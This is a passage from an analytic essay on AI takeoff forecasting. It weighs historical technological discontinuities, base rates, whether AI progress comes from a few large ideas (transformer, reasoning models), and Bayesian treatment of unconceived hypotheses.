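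People often explain the jump by the chain reaction, in which each fission releases neutrons that can cause further fissions. If each fission causes 0.99 more on average, the reaction shrinks to about 1/23,000 of its size after a thousand generations. If each causes 1.01, it grows about 21,000-fold. Adding a little material can therefore turn an inert pile into a violently reactive one. Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's comparison between AI and nuclear physics concerns this change within a single pile, not the jump in the historical record of explosives.

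That leap came mainly from the switch from chemical to nuclear energy. Explosives before 1945 released energy by rearranging the bonds between atoms, while fission releases the far greater energy inside the nucleus. There were no weak early versions partly because plutonium doesn't explode at all below its critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction.

Money is a less convincing explanation. The Manhattan Project cost around $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than anyone had spent on explosives research before, but the first nuclear bomb was likely to bring a large jump whatever the budget. Grace (2015) suggests that the prospect of a large jump partly led to the spending. Physicists mostly came to think nuclear weapons plausible from about 1939, and the United States then spent roughly 1 percent of a year's GDP on them over a few years. Spending small sums every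 year would have made little sense if only an enormous sum could produce anything.

The jump is much less clear on cost. AI Impacts estimates that the early bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent to manufacture, or about $111,000 including the whole programme, in 2014 dollars. TNT cost around $10,400 a ton. The comparison favours TNT because its figure leaves out the rest of the bomb, but it gives no sign that nuclear explosives were suddenly cheap. One explanation, in AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, is that people search hard for improvements in what they care about most and find plenty of small ones. Cost per unit of damage matters more to an army than power per kilogram.

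A smooth trend through the year of a breakthrough is only partly reassuring, because the measure can still change enormously within five years. According to *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, the wartime bombs were competitive with firebombing in cost per death, even including the cost of the Manhattan Project, and by 1950 nuclear weapons were about ten times cheaper.

### Flight, missiles and trends below the record

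The transatlantic flight of 1919 required no new physics. Aeroplanes had existed for 16 years and had been getting faster all that time, but none had crossed the ocean without stopping. Ocean liners held the speed record for the crossing and were improving slowly.

The Wright brothers' 1903 aircraft had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, which ocean liners would average across the Atlantic by about 1909. If it had had the range to cross, it would have been only six years ahead of the trend, too little to count as a discontinuity. But aircraft kept getting faster while their range was still too short for the roughly 1,600 miles of open water. When John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in 1919, they averaged 106 knots, about four times the speed of the record liner, because the first flight to set the Atlantic record drew on 16 years of progress in aircraft.

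The mechanism is easy to write down. Let s₁(t) be the speed of the established technology, s₂(t) the speed of the newcomer and r(t) the newcomer's range. The newcomer can't compete until r(t) reaches the required distance R, so the record is

s₁(t) while r(t) < R, and the larger of s₁(t) and s₂(t) afterwards.

If the newcomer's range reaches R at time t*, the speed record jumps by s₂(t*) − s₁(t*), provided this difference is positive. The jump can occur even if all three curves are smooth. It is larger if the newcomer's speed improves quickly while its range stays below R for a long time.

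A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so it must travel fast to travel far. If we ignore air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, an object launched at 45 degrees with speed v lands at a distance v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. To cover a distance R, it needs an average horizontal speed of √(gR/2). For 2,600 kilometres, this is about 3.6 kilometres per second, or 7,000 knots. The previous record in AI Impacts' data was 288 knots, set by an aircraft. A ballistic missile that flew much slower than 7,000 knots would have fallen into the sea, so the first to cross it had to break the record by a huge margin unless aircraft had already come close to that speed.

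Grace notes that this was predictable. Rockets were improving faster than planes, and anyone who plotted rocket speeds could have estimated when they would be fast enough to reach another continent. The Soviet R-7 first flew successfully in August 1957, at about 10,000 knots. By Grace's rough calculation, it cut the time to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from 14 hours to 24 minutes.

This mechanism resembles Byrnes's scenario, in which a brain-like algorithm suddenly overtakes language models. A forecaster who watches only the leading systems would miss it, just as one who watched only ocean liners would have missed aircraft. But people could measure the speed and range of rockets while they were still useless for crossing oceans. For a neglected approach to AI, it may be unclear what to measure, or how much the approach must improve before it becomes useful.

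### Sempere's fifty technologies

To avoid selecting for discontinuities, Sempere later took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, including aviation, aluminium, condoms and roller coasters. He read mainly the Wikipedia entry for each and judged that 19 had a discontinuity in their history, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, which is 24 percent of the 50 technologies.

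Sempere then guessed that a closer look would confirm a third of the 12 as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense. That would be 4 in 50, or 8 percent. The guess has slight support, because AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the same technologies and found large, robust discontinuities in three. He thinks that requiring robustness excludes real jumps with poor data, such as the printing press.

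His sample is better for estimating how often discontinuities occur, but his judgements of individual cases are weaker. One of the possible big cases is the MOSFET, the transistor that made integrated circuits practical. At first it was slower and less reliable than the older kind, and the trend in computation per dollar barely changed when it appeared in 1959. Another is petroleum, whose use grew rapidly after about 1850. But nobody had been trying to maximise petroleum use, so a better test would be whether the cost of light or heat suddenly fell. Encyclopedia articles tend to emphasise turning points, so anyone who looks for discontinuities in them will probably find too many.

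### Why the yearly rates differ tenfold

Sempere puts the chance of a large, robust discontinuity at about 1 percent a year for technologies that ever have one. AI Impacts gives 0.1 percent a year. Most of the disagreement comes from the different denominators behind the two figures.

Sempere first measured the time from the earliest mention of each technology to its first big jump. The average was 1,055 years, which gives a rate of about 0.1 percent a year and matches the AI Impacts figure. But printing, aluminium and even aviation have histories of many centuries, nearly all of them uneventful. So he left out printing and counted from 1750, or from when the technology began if that was later. The eleven remaining waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which gives about 1.1 percent a year. Both estimates use the same jumps apart from printing, so the rate rose because he excluded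 long periods without a big jump.

AI Impacts' figure has the same weakness. It averages the yearly rates of the individual trends, some of which run for thousands of years. When the researchers pooled the years of all the trends, they got only 0.02 percent a year, even with the smaller and less certain discontinuities included, because the long early periods make up most of those years.

The figures also cover different groups. AI Impacts' 0.1 percent is an average over all its trends, and the figure is 0.2 percent for trends with at least one large, robust jump. Sempere's 1 percent applies only to technologies that have a jump at some point, which nobody can know in advance. He puts the chance that a technology will have one at around 10 percent, which implies about 0.1 percent across all technologies, the same as AI Impacts' average.

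Averaging only the waits that ended in a big jump also makes jumps look more frequent than they are, because it leaves out the technologies that have not yet had one. If the other 38 technologies had each gone 150 years without a big jump, there would be 11 jumps in about 6,700 combined years of history, or 0.16 percent a year.

Choosing a reference class therefore means choosing how to measure time as well as which cases to include. For AI, counting only modern years seems clearly better, since the rate of invention in ancient Egypt has little bearing on a field with thousands of full-time researchers. But even modern calendar years may be a poor unit. AI Impacts' other rate, 1.4 percent per new data point, would imply 0.14 large jumps a year for a benchmark with ten new records a year, more than a hundred times the yearly rate. That is surely too high, because ten small steps in a year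 don't provide ten times as many chances of a century's progress as one bigger step. However, there is no rule for deciding which unit is correct, and the choice matters more here than the difference between the two studies.

Sempere started from these figures and adjusted them for AI by intuition. He estimated perhaps a 30 percent chance that AI ever has a large, robust discontinuity and, if it does, a chance of about 2 percent a year. He said that more thought might change these estimates a lot.

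### From base rates to AI

The sceptical argument from history has three premises:

1. A single advance rarely puts a technological trend far ahead.
2. Nothing we know about AI makes such an advance likelier there than elsewhere.
3. A decisive jump in AI would show up as such an advance.

If all three hold, the chance of a decisive jump in any given year is no higher than the low base rate.

The historical evidence supports the claim that such jumps are rare, but the rates are for a single trend. AI has many abilities that could matter strategically, such as persuasion, hacking and research, and a jump in any one of them might be enough to have a large impact. If there were 20 such abilities, each with an independent 0.1 percent chance of a jump per year, the chance of at least one jump would be about 2 percent a year. Real abilities tend to improve together, so the combined chance is presumably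 less than 20 times the chance for a single ability.

AI Impacts accepts, with reservations, the claim that AI is not special. It finds none of the arguments for a large discontinuity near artificial general intelligence convincing, though it calls the question open. That assessment relied on an earlier count of about five verified discontinuities of more than ten years. The later count is 63, 15 of them robust. The base rate it called "extremely low" has therefore risen, but its replies to the particular arguments don't depend on that rate.

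One of those arguments, close to Byrnes's, is that intelligence may rest on a single simple algorithm, so finding it would be one enormous step. AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and discontinuities have stayed rare. To be persuaded, it would want strong reason to think that intelligence is unusually simple even compared with other inventions, and evidence that simple inventions tend to cause discontinuities. The small size of the genome offers some support for the first claim. I know of no systematic evidence for the second, and Grace lists the role of insights in causing discontinuities as an open question.

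Copying a program can make an existing jump in capability bigger but can't create one. This weakens another argument for expecting a jump from AI, that anyone who has one advanced system can quickly run many copies. The same is true of all software, and a new program usually replaces one that was only slightly worse.

A third argument is that value can have thresholds. A system slightly better than a human worker might be worth far more than one slightly worse. AI Impacts replies by imagining a gun that becomes a hundred times more useful when its bullets pass 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed, so the gun would also be much more expensive, and value for money would hardly jump. This is a good reply when people can see the threshold coming, but it is much weaker for a hidden technique, because nobody spends money to reach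 a threshold they don't know about, just as no one was investing in atomic bombs in 1930.

Some people reject the use of base rates here altogether. Suppose someone in 1800 had learned that a future bomb would use entirely new physics to destroy cities. They could have inferred almost nothing about its power from a thousand years of gunpowder, because that power would depend on the new physics. Likewise, what a new learning algorithm can do depends on facts about learning, which the history of bridges does not affect.

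This objection is not enough on its own, because every start-up that promises to transform an industry can say that its success depends on facts about its own technology, and most of them still fail. Base rates remain the right place to start until someone supplies specific evidence about the mechanism, as physicists did for fission in 1939. The dispute about AI is largely over whether such evidence exists. The record of ordinary technologies is a reasonable guide if future systems are scaled-up versions of present ones. Byrnes expects them to work on a different principle, in which case that record is a much poorer guide and the human brain is the more relevant precedent.

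I think the weakest premise is the one that equates a decisive jump with a discontinuity. AI Impacts measures jumps in years of earlier progress, so the same advance counts for far more in a slow field than in a fast one. If effective compute in AI doubles every six months, the thousandfold gain that Byrnes expects from a new paradigm is about ten doublings, or five years of progress, which is too little to count as even a moderate discontinuity. At that rate, a large discontinuity would require 200 doublings, a factor of about 10⁶⁰. The rarity of large discontinuities is therefore hardly evidence against a thousandfold gain in AI.

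A smooth trend also gives no warning to people who aren't watching it. European ships improved by small steps over centuries, but the Aztecs saw none of those steps before the ships arrived. If a few researchers see steady progress on an obscure measure for a year, a graph drawn later will look continuous, but the result will still have surprised everyone else.

Most discontinuities, however, were far from decisive. The *Great Eastern* and the Paris Gun were failures or close to it, and the George Washington Bridge posed no threat to anyone. Of the ten large, robust events, only nuclear weapons and the long-range missile plausibly gave their first owners a military advantage that rivals urgently needed to match. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States had an intercontinental missile within a few years of the Soviet R-7.

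## Whether progress in AI comes from a few large ideas

The record of bridges and missiles is weak evidence about algorithms. Hanson bases his doubt that one AI team will get far ahead on a broader claim, that most of the value in innovation comes from many small advances. He made this claim in March 2018 on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He grants exceptions, such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans, but thinks computer science and AI have followed the usual pattern so far.

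In Li and colleagues' model, the chance of an early take-off depends on how lumpy progress is, meaning how much of it comes from a few large advances. Hanson makes the same connection in AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. If an AI is on average two centuries away and needs a single discovery that could come at any time, he puts the chance of it arriving next year at half a percent, which he considers high enough to justify doing something now. If it needs many small advances, he expects the wait to be within about 10 percent of the average. Two centuries now looks far too long, but the same reasoning applies to shorter waits.

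### What citations can measure

Hanson's most concrete evidence is citation counts. He quotes an article in *Science* which reports that when each paper's citations are divided by the average for its discipline and year, most disciplines have the same distribution, roughly a lognormal. If progress in machine learning depended much more on a few large ideas than progress in other fields does, he would expect its citations to be more unequal too, and he predicted that they would not be. He also mentions that the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives have risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. He argues that a big idea usually needs many small ones before it works well.

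But a lognormal curve is already skewed. A contributor to the wiki entry *Lumpiness* asks whether such a curve is itself lumpy, and whether Yudkowsky's argument needs more lumpiness than usual. In a lognormal distribution with σ = 1.1, the top 1 percent of papers collect only about 11 percent of the citations, which fits Hanson's description, but the best paper in 10,000 has about 60 times as many citations as the median paper. The second figure matters more to someone worried about a single team pulling ahead, so showing that AI is a typical field would settle less than Hanson hopes.

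Citations may also be a poor measure of value. The same article describes a model in which a paper attracts new citations partly because it already has many. That process could produce a similar curve in every field, even if the fields differ greatly in the true value of their ideas. Hanson considered a related possibility, that citations reflect an advance's rank within its field rather than its size. He thought this would be surprising and wanted clear evidence for it. It seems less surprising than he thought, because citations tend to attract more citations.

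According to the wiki entry, small insights can also have a sudden effect. Each might add almost nothing until the last one completes the set. A commenter on Hanson's post gives the example of the first atomic bomb, where no single improvement raised the yield above zero, but together they raised it to 22 kilotons. Such a project could still have an ordinary citation record.

### AlphaGo Zero

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go by playing against itself. It discarded what people had worked out about the game and still became stronger than its predecessors. Yudkowsky also stressed how fast it improved, and wrote that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM" (his word for a sudden take-off). The example challenged Hanson's view that intelligence consists mostly of many specialised tools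 that take a long time to accumulate.

Hanson replied that one unusually large terrorist attack or earthquake shouldn't much change estimates of how large such events tend to be, because an occasional very large one is already expected under a skewed distribution. He added that two in a row would be stronger evidence.

How much one case should change an estimate depends on how surprising it was. Suppose someone gives 20 percent credence to the view that AI is unusually lumpy. They think a result like AlphaGo Zero was 80 percent likely by 2017 if that view is right, and 30 percent likely if the ordinary view is right. The result should then raise their credence to 40 percent, and a second, independent result like it should raise it to 64 percent. Hanson's reply works only if the result was nearly as likely on the ordinary view as on Yudkowsky's. He says roughly this in the interview, where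 he argues that AlphaGo was a lump but no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing.

Go is also an unusually convenient problem, with fixed rules and a clear winner. Hanson notes that experienced researchers can list the simplifying assumptions that made AlphaGo possible, and are less inclined than outsiders to think that its success will carry over to all other problems.

### One idea whose advantage grew

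A better test is to measure what individual ideas have contributed. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that progress in algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given level by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to find out which ideas were responsible.

The experiments started with a small transformer, the design behind today's leading language models, and replaced one component at a time with an older version. Each test measured how much more computing the model then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes tested reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, the older design that transformers displaced. Multiplying the separate gains would have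 given 21.7, so the improvements partly duplicate one another. Adding published estimates for better data and other techniques brings the total to about 76, still 290 times too small to account for the overall gain.

Much of the missing gain appeared when they varied the amount of training. They trained transformers and LSTMs of different sizes and fitted a curve to the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

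loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here C is the number of operations used in training, A is a constant and 1.9 is the error that no model can remove. The exponent α, which says how quickly the rest of the error falls, was 0.093 for a modern transformer and 0.067 for an LSTM. Setting the two losses equal gives

(LSTM's computing) / (transformer's computing) = k × C^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = k × C^0.39,

where C is now the transformer's computing and k is a constant. Every tenfold increase in C therefore multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.4. To bring the removable error down to 3.4, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as a transformer. To bring it down to 2.5, it needed 29 times as much. The extrapolated figure is about 77 at the training budgets of 2017, the year the transformer appeared, and 352 at those of 2023.

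The other large contribution corrected a mistake about how to use extra computing. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of it on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that the amount of training data should grow as fast as the size of the model. The mistake made little difference in small training runs, but by 2023 correcting it was equivalent to having 3.7 times as much computing. That figure assumes developers had been following the earlier advice, which is unclear for many models.

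Because these gains multiply, their shares of the total have to be compared as logarithms.

| Source of gain, at 2023 training budgets | Factor | Share of the total on a log scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance of model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

These numbers come from very small models. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics chips, and the largest transformer had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, objects that an earlier version of the study extrapolated over five orders of magnitude, and that scale-dependence might change with scale. If the gap between the two exponents is 25 percent narrower or wider, with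 the curves held fixed at 10¹⁶ operations, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860. Developers also spent years learning how to scale transformers, while hardly anyone did the same for LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.

The list of large ideas may also be too short. In the reconstruction, mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, contribute a constant factor of two. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from Forethought, a group that researches the transition to advanced AI, cites two papers that found larger gains that grew with scale, one of them reaching sevenfold at 10²² operations. Replacing two with seven would raise the total to about 11,800 and lower the combined share of the two leading ideas from 88 to 77 percent. Progress would still look concentrated, though in three ideas instead of two.

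### Why both sides can claim the transformer

Yudkowsky's side can argue that one idea outweighed everything else in the study. Even at 2017 budgets, a factor of 77 is more than four years of progress at the average rate Ho and colleagues found.

Hanson's side can argue that much of the benefit took years to arrive. It grew from 77 to 352 over six years as developers bought more chips, and rivals could also read about the transformer and buy chips. The benefit also depended on later research. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, much of the later research on model design made larger amounts of computing usable, for instance by keeping big training runs stable. Small experiments on efficiency capture little of the benefit of such work.

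Hanson's side seems closer to right about speed, and Yudkowsky's about how concentrated the gains were. A smooth trend is also weak evidence of many small ideas. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with increasing amounts of computing. Their efficiency rises by 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary transformer. Someone who saw only the first comparison might infer a steady supply of new ideas, even though the ideas stayed the same and only the amount of computing grew.

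The same arithmetic is less reassuring about undiscovered ideas. If the transformer had remained unknown until 2023, its discoverer might have gained a factor of 352 almost at once. The Forethought essay argues that, in general, the later a scale-dependent idea is found, the larger the gain. But it also explains that such an idea would be hard to miss for long, since by 2026 even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. Delay therefore also makes the discovery easier, provided that somebody tries the idea at scale. They might not, because an algorithm that wins in large tests can do worse than its rivals in small ones.

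Progress since 2019 looks more like Hanson's picture. The Dwarkesh Podcast experiment trained small models on each combination of published model designs and public text collections from successive years. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data accounted for a 12-fold gain by 2025 and better designs for a 3.7-fold gain. The data gains came largely from collecting more of the web and filtering it more carefully. However, the comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a transformer, so it leaves out the largest idea, the transformer itself. Larger models may also benefit less from careful filtering.

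Byrnes draws the opposite lesson from much of the same evidence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, he guesses that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer, amount to less than a factor of ten. He takes this to suggest that once people have the main idea, they soon get close to the best possible version of it. If so, whoever finds his brain-like algorithm won't need a long series of small improvements first.

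Byrnes's own example fits that lesson only partly. A recent program called nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about one six-hundredth of the training cost. He suggests that the saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from tuning the code to the hardware and 8 from better data. Without the cheaper hardware, that is still a hundredfold improvement over seven years. Byrnes argues that his future paradigm wouldn't depend on training data, which would remove the factor of 8. He also expects it to need so little computing that researchers could test ideas very quickly. The argument for a sudden jump depends heavily on that expectation, because the transformer's advantage grew only as fast as people could pay for larger training runs.

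### Reasoning models as a recent test

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. Developers make such a model by training an existing language model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards it for reaching correct answers. The model learns to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies. The extra training probably added less than 20 percent to the computing used in training, according to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025). This seemed a good candidate for a large, sudden idea, since it worked on existing models and hardware.

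Epoch AI estimated the value of the advance behind o1 by calculating how much more computing an ordinary model would have needed to get the same scores. It fitted a curve relating computing to benchmark scores for earlier OpenAI models, then used the curve to find the computing that corresponded to o1's results. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, this was about nine times what GPT-4o had used. Across several benchmarks and models from two companies, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of around 10.

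This estimate is rough because nobody outside the companies knows for certain which ordinary model each reasoning model came from. For the Claude models, about half of the gain seemed to come from the new training and half from letting the model think for longer. Thinking for longer made the models write 10 to 20 times as much text, so part of the gain in effective compute was extra computing on each answer.

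A tenfold gain is large for one idea, but the field as a whole gains that much quickly. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth in training computing for the largest models at about fivefold a year and the growth in algorithmic efficiency at two- to sixfold a year. If efficiency triples each year, effective compute grows fifteenfold, so a tenfold gain is worth about ten months of progress and a hundredfold gain about 20 months. Both are far short of the ten years of progress that AI Impacts uses as a yardstick for historical discontinuities.

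Software may be improving even faster than that. Epoch AI's more recent best guess is about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, gives a higher estimate of how fast the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls. On either estimate, the arrival of reasoning models amounted to at most about a year of ordinary software progress.

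The gains were also uneven. Reasoning models did far better in mathematics and science, but they showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, and OpenAI reportedly found little benefit for personal writing. The training works best when a computer can check the answer, which is much harder for a short story than for a sum.

On broader measures, reasoning models seem to have brought faster progress rather than a one-time jump. After the first ones appeared, the best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. But the acceleration may have had other causes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates it to April 2024, five months before o1-preview. The evaluation group METR measures the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete,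 and a post about its results, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, finds that this length began growing faster in February or March 2024. Several models without built-in reasoning lie on the faster trend.

As with the transformer, the full value of the idea emerged gradually. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvement by expanding the later stages of training. Epoch AI thinks o3 may have had a newer base model, in which case some of its improvement came from that model. The Forethought essay suggests that this kind of reinforcement learning probably also works better at larger scale, because it can only reward a model that sometimes succeeds.

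Reasoning models also did not give OpenAI a lasting lead. The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with o1 within months, using less computing power for training. Reasoning models are perhaps the best recent example of a single idea with broad effects, and they fell well short of a decisive jump. But they are only one case, and Hanson's warning about AlphaGo Zero applies to them too. One moderate advance should not much reduce anyone's estimate of how large the next might be.

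### When a benchmark score jumps

Some apparent jumps come from how people score a test. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and one mistake spoils the answer. Its chance of success is p²⁰, which is 1 percent when p is 0.8, 12 percent when p is 0.9 and 82 percent when p is 0.99. People who graded only final answers would see a new ability appear, even though grading each step would show steady improvement.

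Bengio and colleagues warn that particular capabilities can emerge unpredictably even while overall performance improves steadily. In their example, models' performance at adding large numbers jumped when people prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as the models grew. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are, and don't yet know whether better methods could forecast the next one.

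Scoring does not fully explain the addition example. The models could already do the individual steps, and a change in the instructions let them combine those steps into correct answers. This was a small example of a hidden technique, since it took almost no effort and worked immediately on existing models. A forecaster who had tested the models without that prompt would have underestimated them.

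Scores can also rise when ability doesn't. Bengio and colleagues note that many models may have seen benchmark questions during training, so a high score may partly reflect memory. Benchmarks can also miss what matters in practice: in one study they cite, an AI agent wrote code that worked but needed a lot of human effort before it was usable in a real project. A jump on a single benchmark is therefore weak evidence of a jump in ability, unless it also appears on new questions and in practical work.

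Some thresholds, however, are more than artefacts of testing. In tests from 2025, the best systems completed about half of the software tasks that take people two and a half hours, but less than a quarter of those that take four hours. Many real projects fail if one step goes wrong. For a project with 200 such steps, raising the reliability of each step from 99 to 99.9 percent raises the chance of success from 13 to 82 percent. An ability with serious consequences, such as carrying out a complex cyberattack unaided, could therefore appear quite suddenly without any large idea behind it. But a person or an AI agent can often notice a mistake and repair it, so the rise in success would usually be more gradual.

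## Giving probability to ideas no one has had

The record of AI progress covers only methods that somebody has found. A forecaster who wants to allow for a hidden technique must also give some probability to methods no one has thought of. Philosophers use the term "catch-all hypothesis" for the proposition that the truth is none of the possibilities anyone has formulated so far. Abner Shimony, a philosopher and physicist, proposed it in 1970 as a way for scientists to keep an open mind. Physicists weighing the particle theory of light against the wave theory, for example, should have given some probability to neither being true.

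The need for it follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis H after evidence E arrives:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

The prior, P(H), is the credence in H before the evidence. The likelihood, P(E | H), is the probability of the evidence if H is true. A hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Leaving out the catch-all amounts to giving it a prior of zero, so no result, however strange, can raise the probability that the list is incomplete.

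But the rule needs a prior and a likelihood for every hypothesis, and the catch-all has neither. Scientists can judge the prior of an ordinary theory by comparing it with similar theories, but they can't do this for a theory no one has thought of. They can get an ordinary theory's likelihood by working out what it predicts, but the catch-all makes no predictions because the theories inside it would predict different things.

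### Five infected dishes

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, illustrate the problem with a food inspector who tests dishes for salmonella. She assumes that a careful kitchen infects 1 percent of its dishes and a careless one 20 percent. She tests five dishes and all five are positive. The probability of this is 0.01⁵, or 10⁻¹⁰, for a careful kitchen and 0.2⁵, or 0.00032, for a careless one. If she started with equal priors and considers no other explanation, she should now be 99.99997 percent sure that the kitchen is careless.

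Yet even a careless kitchen would produce this result only once in 3,125 inspections. Suppose she adds a third hypothesis, "something else", with prior τ and likelihood x, and splits the remaining prior equally between the other two. The probability that the kitchen is careless is then

0.00032 × (1 − τ)/2 ÷ [(0.00032 + 10⁻¹⁰) × (1 − τ)/2 + τx].

The table shows this probability for several values of τ and x. An x of 0.00032 means "something else" explains the results no better than a careless kitchen does. An x of 1/32 means every possible sequence of five results is considered equally likely, and an x of 1 means five positives were certain.

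| Prior for "something else" (τ) | Careless kitchen if x = 0.00032 | Careless kitchen if x = 1/32 | Careless kitchen if x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% | over 99.9999% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 83.6% | 13.8% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 33.6% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 81.8% | 4.4% | 0.14% |

The probability of a careful kitchen shrinks in the same proportion. With x at 1/32, it falls from 1 in 3.2 million when τ is zero to about 1 in 73 million when τ is 10 percent. The likelihood matters as much as the prior. If two inspectors both give "something else" a prior of 1 percent but use different likelihoods, one can end up 98 percent sure that the kitchen is careless and the other only 1.6 percent sure.

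The catch-all makes this much difference only because both named hypotheses explain the evidence badly. If just two of the five dishes had tested positive, an inspector with τ at 1 percent and x at 1/32 would still have been 97 percent sure that the kitchen was careless.

### Leaving the number blank

Shimony advised against giving the catch-all a number. Wenmackers and Romeijn turn this advice into a method. The inspector can leave τ and x as unknown symbols, or she can make every statement conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses she has listed. Either way, the unknown terms cancel when she compares two listed hypotheses, so she still knows that a careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as a careful one.

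She can also add new hypotheses. If she realizes that the test strips may be contaminated, which would make five positives certain, she moves some prior probability from the catch-all to this hypothesis. If all three named hypotheses have equal priors, contamination is then 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

The philosopher John Earman worried that such withdrawals would leave too little probability for later theories. If the catch-all starts at 10 percent and each new theory takes half of what remains, the tenth gets about 0.01 percent. Wenmackers and Romeijn reply that the worry arises only if the catch-all has a definite probability, because otherwise nobody can say that it is running out.

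Their method yields only conditional beliefs, a limitation they accept. Such beliefs may be enough for a scientist choosing between two theories, but someone worried about a hidden technique needs to know the probability of the catch-all itself. Even if we know that language models are twice as likely as a brain-like algorithm to lead to superintelligence, given that one of the two does, we can't infer the chance that neither will.

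As a compromise, the inspector could give a range of probabilities. If she lets τ run from 0.1 to 10 percent and x from 0.00032 to 1, her probability for a careless kitchen runs from 0.14 to 99.8 percent. That range represents her uncertainty honestly but is too wide to be much use, and she would need evidence about the catch-all itself to narrow it.

### When a new idea turns up

Awareness growth is coming to consider a possibility that one had never thought of before. The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for it in 2013, which they call reverse Bayesianism. Suppose A and B are two possibilities that a person already had in mind and that can't both be true. If P is the person's credence before the new idea and P⁺ the credence after it, the rule requires

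P⁺(A) / P⁺(B) = P(A) / P(B).

For example, a forecaster might give 60 percent to language models reaching superintelligence first, 30 percent to a brain-like algorithm and 10 percent to something else. They then hear of a third route and decide that it and all remaining unknown routes deserve 25 percent between them. Under the rule, the first two drop to 50 and 25 percent, which keeps their ratio at two to one. The rule is attractive because a new idea changes existing beliefs as little as possible.

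Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that this is not a general requirement of rationality. In one of their counterexamples, you see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late. You conclude that they are having an affair. Someone then points out that they may be planning a surprise birthday party for you, a possibility you had not considered. An affair now seems less likely relative to an innocent friendship.

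Suppose your prior was 5 percent for an affair and 95 percent for friendship, and you thought a secret visit had a probability of 50 percent given an affair and 1 percent given friendship. Seeing the visit raises the probability of an affair to 72 percent. Then you think of the party and realise that friends might well meet in secret, so you raise the 1 percent to 10. The probability of an affair falls to 21 percent. The new idea has changed how well an old hypothesis explains the evidence you already had.

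Defenders of the rule can say that you first became aware of the party, which left the ratio unchanged, and then learned something that changed it. Steele and Stefánsson answer that nothing else happened that could have caused this second step. Defenders can also say that you reasoned carelessly and should have allowed for innocent explanations from the start. But you lacked the thought that made the better inference possible, and awareness growth supplies such thoughts.

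The counterexamples seem to refute the rule as a universal law. It still works when the new possibility has no bearing on the comparison between the old ones, and it suits the rival scientific theories that Wenmackers and Romeijn had in mind better than everyday cases. It is less clear what should replace the rule. Aronowitz objects in *The Problem of New Theories* that Steele and Stefánsson's account is hard to test because it lets any ratio shift. Aronowitz also suggests that the right response to a new theory depends partly on where it came from, since some theories come from careful analogies and others are whims.

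For AI forecasts, this means that the probability given to a new idea may not simply come out of the share set aside for "other". A forecaster who hears for the first time that someone might map an entire cortex in detail has reason to raise the probability of the brain-like algorithm relative to that of language models, even before the mapping is done.

### What people can know about an unnamed idea

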